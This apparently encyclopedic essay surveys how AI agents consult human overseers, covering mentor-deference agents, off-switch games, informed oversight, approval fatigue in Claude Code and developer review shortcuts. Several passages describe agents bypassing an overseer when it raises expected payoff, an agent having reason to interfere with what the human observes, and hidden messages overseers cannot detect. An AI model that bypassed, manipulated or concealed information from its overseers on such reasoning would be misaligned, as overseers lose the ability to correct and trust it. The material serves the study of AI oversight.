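# Explaining a decision to an overseer who cannot follow it

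## Agents that ask before they act

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, sending payments, moving a robot arm, or advising the people who run a city. Some designs for safe agents require the agent to consult a human, called the overseer, before it takes a risky or unfamiliar step. But the overseer can only answer the question as the agent puts it, and an agent that knows far more than its overseer has to leave out most of the situation. Even an agent that is not trying to mislead anyone has to choose what to tell the overseer.

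### Why an agent would ask

The main argument for asking before acting is that some errors cannot be undone. Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error, which works as long as later good results can make up for a bad start. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's experience tells it which is which. Trying either action commits the agent to the outcome permanently, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help.

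In the design that Plaut and colleagues propose, the agent can turn at any step to a mentor who already knows the answer, and the mentor shows the action they would take in that state. The agent asks when the state is unlike any it has met before, and it reuses what it learned when a similar state comes up. Under standard assumptions of learning theory, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and so does the rate of questions. The convergence can be very slow. If it takes ten numbers to describe a state, the bound on the total shortfall grows as the number of steps to the power 21/22, almost as fast as the number of steps itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, recommends a designated supervisor for every high-stakes use of AI.

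Developers of commercial systems have a more everyday reason to want agents to ask, which is that an agent may not know what the user wants. OpenAI's document on how its models should behave (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask before taking them. But Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, treats checking in more than a simple task needs as a fault. A well-behaved agent therefore rarely asks, and its questions tend to concern the cases with the least precedent.

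### The pessimistic agent

Mentor deference is a design in which the agent hands a decision to a trusted human when it is unsure or detects a risk of a bad outcome. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out a version in full mathematical detail for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. They were addressing the problem that nobody can list all the bad outcomes in advance and simply program an agent to avoid them.

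The agent starts with a very large set of world-models. A world-model is a hypothesis about how the environment behaves: given everything that has happened so far and the next action, it yields probabilities for the next observation and the next reward. The agent gives each one a starting probability and updates these by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. At every timestep it ranks the world-models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a fixed share of its belief, written β. It then considers each possible policy (a complete plan for how to act in any circumstances), works out the expected future reward of that policy in each of the kept models, and notes the lowest figure. It prefers the policy whose lowest figure is highest:

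$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of kept world-models, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected future reward of policy π if world-model ν is true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gives four world-models probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, and β is 0.95. It keeps the first three, which together cover 98%. A bold plan would earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in those three worlds, and a cautious plan would earn 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. An ordinary reward-maximiser picks the bold plan, which is better on average. The pessimistic agent compares the plans' worst outcomes, 0.1 and 0.5, and picks the cautious plan.

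Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor. Alongside its world-models, it holds mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor chooses actions. It draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates the reward it could expect if that mentor acted in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random positive margin, the mentor decides. In the example, the agent's own figure is 0.5. If the draw gives the mentor a value of 0.8, the agent defers when the margin is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time if the margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The agent also always defers if the worst case of every available plan is zero.

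Cohen and Hutter prove two things about this agent. The first is a safety result. For any event that has never happened and that a computer could detect within set limits of time and memory, an agent with β close enough to 1 will probably never, in its whole lifetime, be the one to make it happen. An event that the mentor would never cause therefore probably never happens. The designers don't need to be able to define the event, or even to have thought of it.

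For any such event, the proof uses a world-model in the agent's set that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and gives zero reward from then on. No evidence can count against this model before the event happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps this model among those it considers, so any action that would trigger the event has a worst case of zero reward. The agent picks another action, or defers if there is none. The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the model's starting probability. If that probability is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within one hundred-millionth of 1.

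The second result is that, in the limit of an endless run, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. They also assume that the true environment is among the world-models and that the mentor's true policy is among the mentor-models. Cohen acknowledges in a post of the same title on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen, 2020) that the agent is "definitely not tractable" and that, at a level of pessimism high enough to trust, it might never become much better than a human.

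### What the mentor can see and do

Mathematically, the mentor is a function that takes the entire history of actions, observations and rewards and outputs the next action. The agent sends the mentor no message, because the mentor already has every observation the agent has. The mentor takes over and chooses the action itself, rather than approving one the agent proposes.

The safety theorem requires only that the mentor not cause the catastrophe, not that the mentor understand that history. A human who acts alone can often meet this requirement easily. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet we might trust them not to take it by accident, because it is too complicated to hit upon. That protection is lost when the human's job is to approve plans the agent has written, because the agent can propose such a sequence and the human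 may approve it without recognising the danger. The theorem does not cover this arrangement, which is what most people mean by a human in the loop.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) loosens the assumptions about the mentor by allowing several, who may be human operators or trusted AI systems. The agent believes that rewards could fall to a very large negative number, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects to gain little and risk a great deal by trying something new. A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's forecast of its rewards drops below a fixed threshold, and for longer stretches at random moments that become rarer with time. The agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, at a known rate. If the imagined penalty is severe enough, the agent never triggers a simple catastrophic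 event before a mentor does.

Ebtekar and Cohen say that a mentor needs to know only one safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. Switching the agent off would count. This is a much easier job for a person who cannot follow the agent's reasoning. But they acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it also forgoes beneficial outcomes that no mentor could have reached. They add that a mentor inherits the situation earlier decisions produced, and that whether mentors can stay safe from there needs study. An overseer who always falls back on the known safe option will be fairly safe but will get little from an agent that knows more. To get more, the overseer has to judge the agent's proposal, which requires the agent to explain it.

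*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) drops the shared view of the situation altogether. In its model, which builds on the off-switch game (a model of when a machine should let a human stop it), a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot's cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the floor operator cannot read the sensor data and can only trust the proposal or step in. This is much closer to real oversight, but the robot can communicate only by asking, so it cannot tell the operator about the bracket.

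### The exchange in five steps

With a message added, the exchange runs as follows.

1. **What the agent knows.** This includes its observations, its forecasts for each option and its doubts about them. For a capable agent it may amount to far more than a person could read in a working life.
2. **What the agent writes.** The decision report is the message an agent gives its overseer when it asks for an answer. The agent picks the facts, the order, the wording and the options on offer.
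3. **What the overseer takes in.** Attention is limited and background knowledge varies, so the overseer's picture of the matter will differ from the text of the report, and differ more from what the agent knows.
4. **The answer.** It may be a yes, a no, a question in return or an instruction to do something else. The overseer gives it on the strength of that picture.
5. **What the agent does with the answer.** It acts, holds off or revises the plan, and it may treat the answer as guidance for similar cases later.

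Information lost at any step is missing from every later step. If the agent leaves out the one fact that would have changed the overseer's mind, the overseer cannot recover it by reading the report carefully, and an agent that faithfully follows the answer will carry out a decision the overseer would not have made with that fact. The timing of the question also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the human is being notified and has no control. The survey also warns against treating the human in the loop as a safeguard that is simply present or absent, because a person who approves a plan sees different things from one who watches it run or inspects the result.

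An honest agent, as defined here, says only what it believes and does not try to create false beliefs. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and basically never deceive anyone, though Claude may keep its opinions to itself. Anthropic also asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want. The definition here leaves out that duty because every decision report omits nearly everything, so every report would break a rule against omission. The definition rules out lies and deliberately misleading half-truths, but it does not determine which few of the thousands of available facts the report should include.

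### The water example

A city disinfects its drinking water with chlorine. An agent advising the city manager recommends switching to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. Chlorine forms by-products in the water, some of which may harm health, and chloramine forms fewer because it is less reactive. The manager has the authority to approve the switch but no training in chemistry. The agent has read the treatment records, the pipe inventory and the research literature, and it knows that the change can dissolve lead scale, the mineral crust inside old lead pipes, into the drinking water.

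The agent and the manager are invented, but the chemistry comes from Washington, D.C. The Washington Aqueduct, which treats the city's water, replaced chlorine with chloramine in November 2000 (The Washington Times, 2004). It did so because of a federal rule on disinfection by-products, according to *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results*, a page by the local utility, DC Water. The switch worked for that purpose. Trihalomethanes, one regulated family of by-products, fell from a high quarterly average of 84 parts per billion in 1999 to 46 in 2006, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2007 fact sheet *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*.

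But lead levels rose. Federal rules set an action level of 15 micrograms per litre, and a utility exceeds it when more than a tenth of the sampled homes are above that level. Washington exceeded it in the monitoring period from July 2000 to June 2001 and repeatedly until the end of 2004.

EPA's explanation begins in the mid-1990s, when Washington raised its chlorine dose to control bacteria. Strong chlorine keeps the water's oxidation-reduction potential high, so the water readily oxidises what it touches. This probably turned the lead on the pipe walls into lead dioxide, a Pb(IV) compound that barely dissolves. The switch to chloramine lowered the potential, and the scale shifted towards Pb(II) compounds. These dissolve more easily, especially when the water's pH is low or unsteady, and Washington's had ranged from about 7.0 to 8.9. To investigate, EPA researchers ran X-ray diffraction on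 the scale in lead service lines (the pipes that join a house to the main) taken from the city's system. The agency names the lead service lines as the primary source, and the earlier chlorine dosing, the pH and the change of disinfectant as likely contributors.

Past measurements did not reveal the risk. Lead readings in the mid-1990s were low because the Pb(IV) scale remained stable at the low pH, while the federal lead rule was based on the assumption that Pb(II) scale was dominant. In February 2000, nine months before the switch, EPA had designated pH adjustment as the city's method of corrosion control, with a target range of 7.7 to 8.5 (EPA 2004).

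The remedy was orthophosphate, a corrosion inhibitor that forms a protective coating on the pipe. The authorities added it to part of the system on June 1, 2004 and to all of it from August 23. According to a January 2005 release listed on EPA's *Newsroom* page, lead levels had improved but still exceeded the federal level. They fell below it in the first full monitoring period after citywide treatment began. In later guidance, EPA tells utilities to study corrosion before they introduce chloramine. Many other cities put off the change because they feared a lead crisis of their own, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Keeping lead out of drinking water when switching disinfectants*.

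Going back to chlorine was not simple either. Thomas Jacobus, the aqueduct's general manager, told The Washington Times in April 2004 that it would break the federal rules on by-products. If chloramine had caused the lead problem, he said, "we didn't know it at the time." The agent in the water example knows about this risk, so its best advice is probably to switch only after studying the pipes and adding orthophosphate. A manager who hears only that chloramine cuts by-products has no reason to insist on those two steps.

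## What happens to deference when the human knows less

The city manager in the water example can refuse the agent's plan but cannot judge it. A few related game-theory models show, for simplified cases, whether it is still worth asking such a person. They compare what the agent and its overseer achieve together when the agent asks and when it acts alone.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets up the simplest of these models. An agent is considering one action, whose value to a human is $U_a$. This value is positive if the action would leave the human better off and negative if it would leave them worse off. The agent's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but people cannot write down their preferences exactly, so the agent has only a probability distribution over $U_a$. It can act at once, which yields $U_a$, or switch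 itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields $U_a$, or switch the agent off, which yields 0.

Suppose the agent assigns a 75% probability to the action being worth +4 and a 25% probability to it being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the agent waits, a rational human who knows their own preferences allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 3 on average. That is 2 more than acting at once, and the difference is the expected loss that the human prevents.

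In general, the agent's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The human's answer is information about whether $U_a$ is above or below zero. So this agent needs no pessimism to defer, unlike the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter. It defers because it expects a better average result.

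All of this depends on the human's answer being connected to $U_a$. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would yield a mixture of $U_a$ and 0, and the agent could do at least as well by picking the better of the two itself. Most people are more reliable than a coin but less reliable than a perfect judge. If the human in the illustration errs with probability ε, waiting is worth 3 − 5ε, which beats acting at once as long as ε is below 40%. But an agent that is certain the action is worth exactly 1 gets only 1 − ε by waiting, so any chance of error is a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler would not understand a fault.

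In the paper's model of human error, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. That is reasonable for someone who is careless or tired, but it fits an uninformed overseer badly. The city manager who has never heard of lead scale is as likely to approve the switch to chloramine when it would poison people as when it would not.

### When each side sees only part of the situation

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. Their game runs as follows:

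1. Chance picks a state of the world, $S$, from a probability distribution that both players know.
2. The agent and the human each receive an observation that depends on the state. Neither sees the other's observation.
3. The agent acts, switches itself off, or waits for the human.
4. If the agent waits, the human either allows the action or switches the agent off.
5. Both receive the same payoff: $u_a(S)$ if the action went ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it did not.

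A policy is a rule that assigns a move to each observation a player might receive. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, the two policies that together give the highest expected payoff. The game lasts one round, both players are rational and receive the same payoff, and asking doesn't reduce it.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. The overseer wants an agent to delete some files. The overseer's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the overseer knows which. The agent has obtained code for the job. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

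| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 machine, but legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0 and leaves the files where they were. Working code is worth more on version 2.0 because that system is faster.

Suppose the agent always asks. An overseer on version 1.0 faces a payoff of +3 or −5 with equal probability, which averages −1, so the overseer refuses. An overseer on version 2.0 faces −1 or +5, which averages +2, so the overseer agrees. The four combinations are equally likely, so the expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

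Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The overseer follows the same rule as before. The expected payoff is (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal policy pair.

The gain comes entirely from the +3. An overseer on version 1.0 has to refuse all code for fear of a crash, including the code that would have worked. The agent recovers that case by running legacy code without asking. But it then also runs legacy code on version 2.0, which an informed overseer would have stopped. Neither the agent nor the overseer is irrational or selfish, yet the agent does best by sometimes bypassing the overseer, which never happens in the original game when the human is rational.

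Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that bypasses the overseer to avoid shutdown may still be a worry, even if it does so only when this serves the overseer's own payoff, because a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about.

The paper also identifies two situations in which it is simple to say whether the agent should ask. Both involve a redundant observation, meaning one that adds nothing about the state to what the other player has already seen. When the agent's observation is redundant, the agent can always ask without loss. When the human's is redundant, the agent never needs to ask. This holds even if neither of them knows the full state. An overseer who knows less than the agent about pipes and chemistry is therefore still worth consulting if they know something the agent does not, such as which risks the city would accept. In the File Deletion Game, each side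 has half of the information needed, so neither simple case applies.

### Adding a message that the overseer might misread

In the game above, the agent can ask for permission but cannot say which code it has. Suppose it can add one line to its question, either "this is legacy code" or "this is modern code". The figures in this part are new calculations from the payoff table of Garber and colleagues, who do not consider misreading.

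If the overseer always understands the line, they approve exactly the two combinations that work, and asking every time yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2. No policy can do better than that. But suppose the overseer takes the line to mean its opposite with probability $q$, and acts on what they think it says:

| Situation | Understood | Misread |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, legacy code | runs, +3 | refused, 0 |
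| Version 1.0, modern code | refused, 0 | runs, −5 |
| Version 2.0, legacy code | refused, 0 | runs, −1 |
| Version 2.0, modern code | runs, +5 | refused, 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **−1.5** |

The expected payoff of always asking is then 2(1 − q) − 1.5q = 2 − 3.5q. Acting alone on legacy code still yields 7/4, because the overseer's best rule in that arrangement ignores the line and depends only on the version number. So always asking is better only if 2 − 3.5q is greater than 7/4, which requires $q$ to be below 1/14, or about 7%. If the overseer understands the agent only nine times out of ten, acting alone on legacy code is better.

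The threshold is so strict because acting alone already captures most of the possible gain. The extra questions prevent only one bad outcome, the −1 when legacy code runs on version 2.0, and preventing it gains a quarter of a point on average. Each misreading loses 3.5 points on average. Asking would remain worthwhile at a higher rate of misreading if the agent's mistakes when acting alone were more harmful. For example, if running legacy code on version 2.0 lost 3 points instead of 1, acting alone would yield 5/4, asking would yield 2 − 4q, and the threshold would rise to 3/16, or about 19%.

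The formula $2 - 3.5q$ holds only up to $q = 1/6$. Beyond that, an overseer on version 2.0 who knows how often they misread should approve regardless of how they read the line, because the risk of wrongly refusing a +5 outweighs the risk of approving a −1. The payoff is then $7/4 - 2q$. At $q = 3/8$, an overseer on version 1.0 should start ignoring the line as well, and the payoff returns to 1, the same as if the agent had sent nothing.

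This suggests a way to measure what a message is worth. The value of a message is the expected payoff of the best decision the overseer can make with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision they can make without it:

$$V(M) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}[u(d,S)\mid M]\Big] - \max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}[u(d,S)]$$

Here $d$ is the overseer's decision, $M$ is the message as the overseer understands it, and both terms are conditional on what the overseer already knows. When the agent always asks, a clear line about the code is worth 2 − 1 = 1. If the overseer misreads the line one time in ten, it is worth 0.65.

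By this measure, a fact that would not change the decision has no value, however important it is. If the city manager already intends to approve chloramine because it cuts by-products, another page about by-products is worth nothing, but a sentence about lead scale could be worth a great deal. The value is never negative, but only because the formula assumes the overseer makes the best possible decision. An overseer who often misreads the message but still trusts their reading of every line can do worse than one who receives no message. In the File Deletion Game, this happens when $q$ is above 2/7.

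### Why better information can mean fewer questions

It would be natural to expect an agent to ask more often as its overseer learns more. Garber and colleagues show that this can fail, with a variant of the game that has three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

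If the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best to ask every time. The overseer approves only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. If the overseer sees the full number, the best arrangement is for the agent to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B. The overseer then approves on 1.1 and 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Seeing the full number lets the overseer answer usefully about code B, by refusing on 1.0 and approving on 1.1. Those answers would both be wrong for code A, so the agent does better not to ask about it.

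Making the agent less informed does not reliably help either. In another example, the agent offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. When it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it does best to ask if there are few or some. If it can tell only whether there are more than a few, it asks only when there are few.

In these examples the human gets no message, but can still learn something from being asked. An overseer who knows that the agent asks only about modern code can infer from a question that the code is modern. An agent that can convey everything it has observed doesn't need to limit its questions, because it can always ask without loss. If the human could instead tell the agent everything they know, the agent would never need to ask.

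With a limited channel, a little communication can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent faces one of three cases, two rare and one common, and the human has one of four equally likely observations. The payoffs below are already multiplied by the probability of the agent's case, so one can add them across a row:

| Human's observation | Rare case 1 | Rare case 2 | Common case |
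|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the agent should always ask. The human approves only on observation 4, for an expected payoff of 30/4. If the agent can send one of two messages, it can ask only in the two rare cases, use the message to show which one has occurred, and act alone in the common case. This raises the payoff to 39/4. Since the rare cases can be arbitrarily rare, a single bit of communication can change the agent from always asking to almost never asking. With a third message, it could identify every case and would always ask again.

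These exact numbers produce a tie, because the agent could also earn 39/4 by asking every time, using one message for rare case 1 and the other for everything else. Shrinking the two losses of 1 to 0.75 breaks the tie in favour of asking less, so the result does not depend on the tie. The agent uses its few messages for the cases where a mistake does the most harm, and including the common case would make those messages less informative. A decision report to a layperson is a similarly limited channel, so an agent that becomes somewhat better at explaining itself will not necessarily ask more.

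More information and more messages never lower the payoff of the optimal pair, provided the human draws the right conclusions from being asked. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what the question reveals and decides only from their own observation. They consider this more realistic, citing experiments in which people who cannot coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two about what the other player will do. Seeing more can lower the payoff for such a human. In one example, a human who sees little detail approves most proposals and leaves the agent to filter out the bad ones, for a payoff of 1/2. When the human sees more detail, they start refusing a category that is bad on average but good in half its cases, and the payoff drops to 1/3. An agent could then have a reason to interfere with what the human observes.

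### Informed oversight

A complete message would remove the difficulty, but even an overseer who is smarter than the agent may not get one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. It arises in training, where an overseer scores an agent's outputs and the agent learns to produce whatever scores well. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, states the problem formally. The agent produces an output $y$, whose true value is $U(y)$, and the overseer gives it a reward $B(y)$. The reward encourages good work only if it estimates $U(y)$ as well as the agent could. Even a smarter overseer may not manage this, because the agent may have had thoughts while producing $y$ that the overseer did not.

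In one example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in part of the solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if there are several solutions, the overseer may find a different one and be unable to tell whether the agent's partial answer belongs to a complete solution. In another example, the agent must produce pictures of cats with no hidden messages. The overseer cannot tell which pictures contain a message, so it has to score them all alike.

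A comment on the Arbital page points out that the Sudoku agent can justify its answer by showing the full solution. In the picture example, there can be a short proof that a picture contains a hidden message, but not that it contains none. Most real decisions have arguments on both sides, and the commenter asks how an overseer could draw out the negative ones. An honest agent would volunteer the Sudoku solution and admit to a hidden message, but the overseer would still have to trust its assurance that a picture had none.

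### When the question itself is the warning

The warehouse robot in Tong's model cannot explain itself, but it can still warn the operator by choosing when to ask. The operator, in turn, is the only one who knows how much they value speed over safety. The fast grasp is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket has collapsed.

Before the robot asks anything, the operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The grasp looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so the operator would let the robot go ahead. They would step in only if they put the chance of a hazard above about 34%. The robot can see that the bracket has collapsed, but asking would take time worth 100 and would not change the operator's mind, so it does not ask and the stack probably falls.

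Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question then raises the operator's estimate from 30% to 100%, and an operator who cares about safety stops the grasp. Tong assumes the robot sees a 50% chance that it is dealing with such an operator. Averaged over all shelves, the gain is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per grasp. The operator's initial estimate no longer affects whether the robot should ask.

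This works only because the robot stays silent about sound shelves. If it asked about every grasp, its questions would not warn the operator of anything, and the operator would be back at +49. A question can signal a hazard in Tong's example because the only choice is between going ahead and stopping, but it cannot convey that the city should study its pipes and add orthophosphate before it switches to chloramine.

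### Costs, repetition and human error

Several of these results assume that asking carries no penalty, and Garber and colleagues note that earlier work showed the original off-switch result depends on this assumption. In the File Deletion Game, if each question deducts $c$ points, always asking yields 2 − 3.5q − c. Acting alone on legacy code requires a question only half the time and yields 7/4 − c/2. Asking every time is then better only if $q$ is below (1 − 2c)/14. A penalty of a quarter of a point, a twentieth of the best outcome's value, halves the level of misreading below which always asking is better, from 1/14 to 1/28. With a penalty of half a point or more, asking every time is no better even if the human is a perfect reader.

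A single-round model also leaves out learning. In Tong's repeated version, the operator can learn from accidents because 90% of grasps from a collapsed bracket end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and none do when the shelf is sound. This doesn't help when the first accident is irreversible. The robot can also keep asking only about hazards until the operator notices the pattern, though this wastes a question at the start. Nobody has yet worked out how best to combine the two. An earlier model, *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), covers many successive decisions, but its agent has no private knowledge, and its incentive to ask comes from learned rewards rather than doubt about what the human wants.

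Human error has had more attention, mostly as error about preferences. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) describes a trade-off for designers: an agent too sure of what an irrational human wants has less reason to leave the off switch alone, while one too unsure asks the human so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, an agent must have some uncertainty if it is to leave the switch alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command to the game. In both 2025 models, the human sends the message and the agent has to work out what the human meant. With a decision report, the agent sends the message, and how often the overseer misreads it depends on how much a person can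 take in.

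## How much an overseer can take in

An overseer reads at a limited speed, can think about only a few things at once, and gets tired. These limits determine how much of what the agent knows the overseer can take in before answering.

### From 27 hours to two minutes

Adults read silently at about 240 words per minute on average. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023) gives this as a correction to the older figure of 300. The 94 Dutch-speaking adults in the study read short paragraphs at the level of a newspaper article and averaged 252 words per minute, ranging from 129 to 878. The city manager would probably read a report on water chemistry more slowly.

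Working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, is a tighter limit. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that it holds about four chunks, which are groups of items a person has learned to treat as one. Experts fit more into each chunk, so an overseer who lacks the background can keep less of a report in mind.

Meanwhile, the work behind a report is getting longer. The evaluation group METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

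Suppose an agent does 27 hours' worth of skilled work and then asks for a decision in a report that takes two minutes to read. Twenty-seven hours is 1,620 minutes, so the compression ratio is 810 to 1. At a reading speed of 240 words per minute, the report can have 480 words, or about 18 for each hour of work. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate for another year, it will grow about tenfold, and a report of the same length will have fewer than two words for each hour.

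This exaggerates the loss, because the overseer doesn't need to hear about every keystroke or dead end. It may be fairer to count choices. If the work involved one real choice every half hour, there were 54 of them. Explaining what the agent chose, what it rejected and what could go wrong takes perhaps 60 words per choice, so the report has room for eight choices. The overseer may have about four of those in mind when answering. The agent has settled the other 46 without telling anyone, and some of them may well be wrong, because a model working at its time horizon fails half the time.

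### What repeated requests do

The agent could instead ask about each choice as it comes up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

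A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

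The testers had no files of their own at risk, so people guarding their own work might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these requests. The setting is less likely to explain the decline during a session, because it stayed the same throughout.

A small calculation gives an idea of what this does to the value of asking. In the off-switch example, where the action was worth +4 with a probability of 75% and −8 otherwise, asking a perfect overseer added 2 to the average result. If the overseer allows every good action but stops only a share $c$ of the bad ones, asking is worth

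$$0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 8 \times (1 - c) = 1 + 2c$$

Acting without asking has a value of 1. Asking an overseer who catches 17% of the bad actions adds 0.34, and asking a tired overseer who catches 5% adds 0.10. If the tired overseer also refuses 3% of the good actions by mistake, that takes away 0.09, so asking adds only 0.01 overall.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

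Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans probably give people more to disagree about than single commands do. They also arrive less often, and each one covers a whole job.

### The shortcuts developers take

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they oversee coding agents. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. The developers set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent, but they rarely watched it work. Most of the oversight they described was checking the result afterwards, using four shortcuts.

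Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did. One looked only at the plan and the result, and didn't care what happened in between. Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed summaries and code for anything that looked odd. When the subject was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line but admitted that they weren't qualified to judge Go code. The city manager would be in much the same position after reading every line of a report on lead scale.

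Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers find it hard to read code they didn't write, and they have to review everything again after each fix because the agent may have changed something else. One developer did approve every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

Relying on the plan is the most relevant shortcut, because an agent reporting a decision usually asks the overseer to approve a plan. An honest agent's plan describes what the agent intends at the time, but a long task then raises choices the agent didn't foresee. One developer described agents that make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it, and decide differently hours later. Even an overseer who reads plans carefully will miss decisions like these.

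Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. The study also doesn't measure how often the shortcuts let errors through. Longer tasks leave more to check, so they probably make the shortcuts more tempting.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

A break can relieve an overseer's fatigue, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also does slower damage by eroding the skills that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices and knows about what is going on, but the operator still has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in rare and difficult cases.

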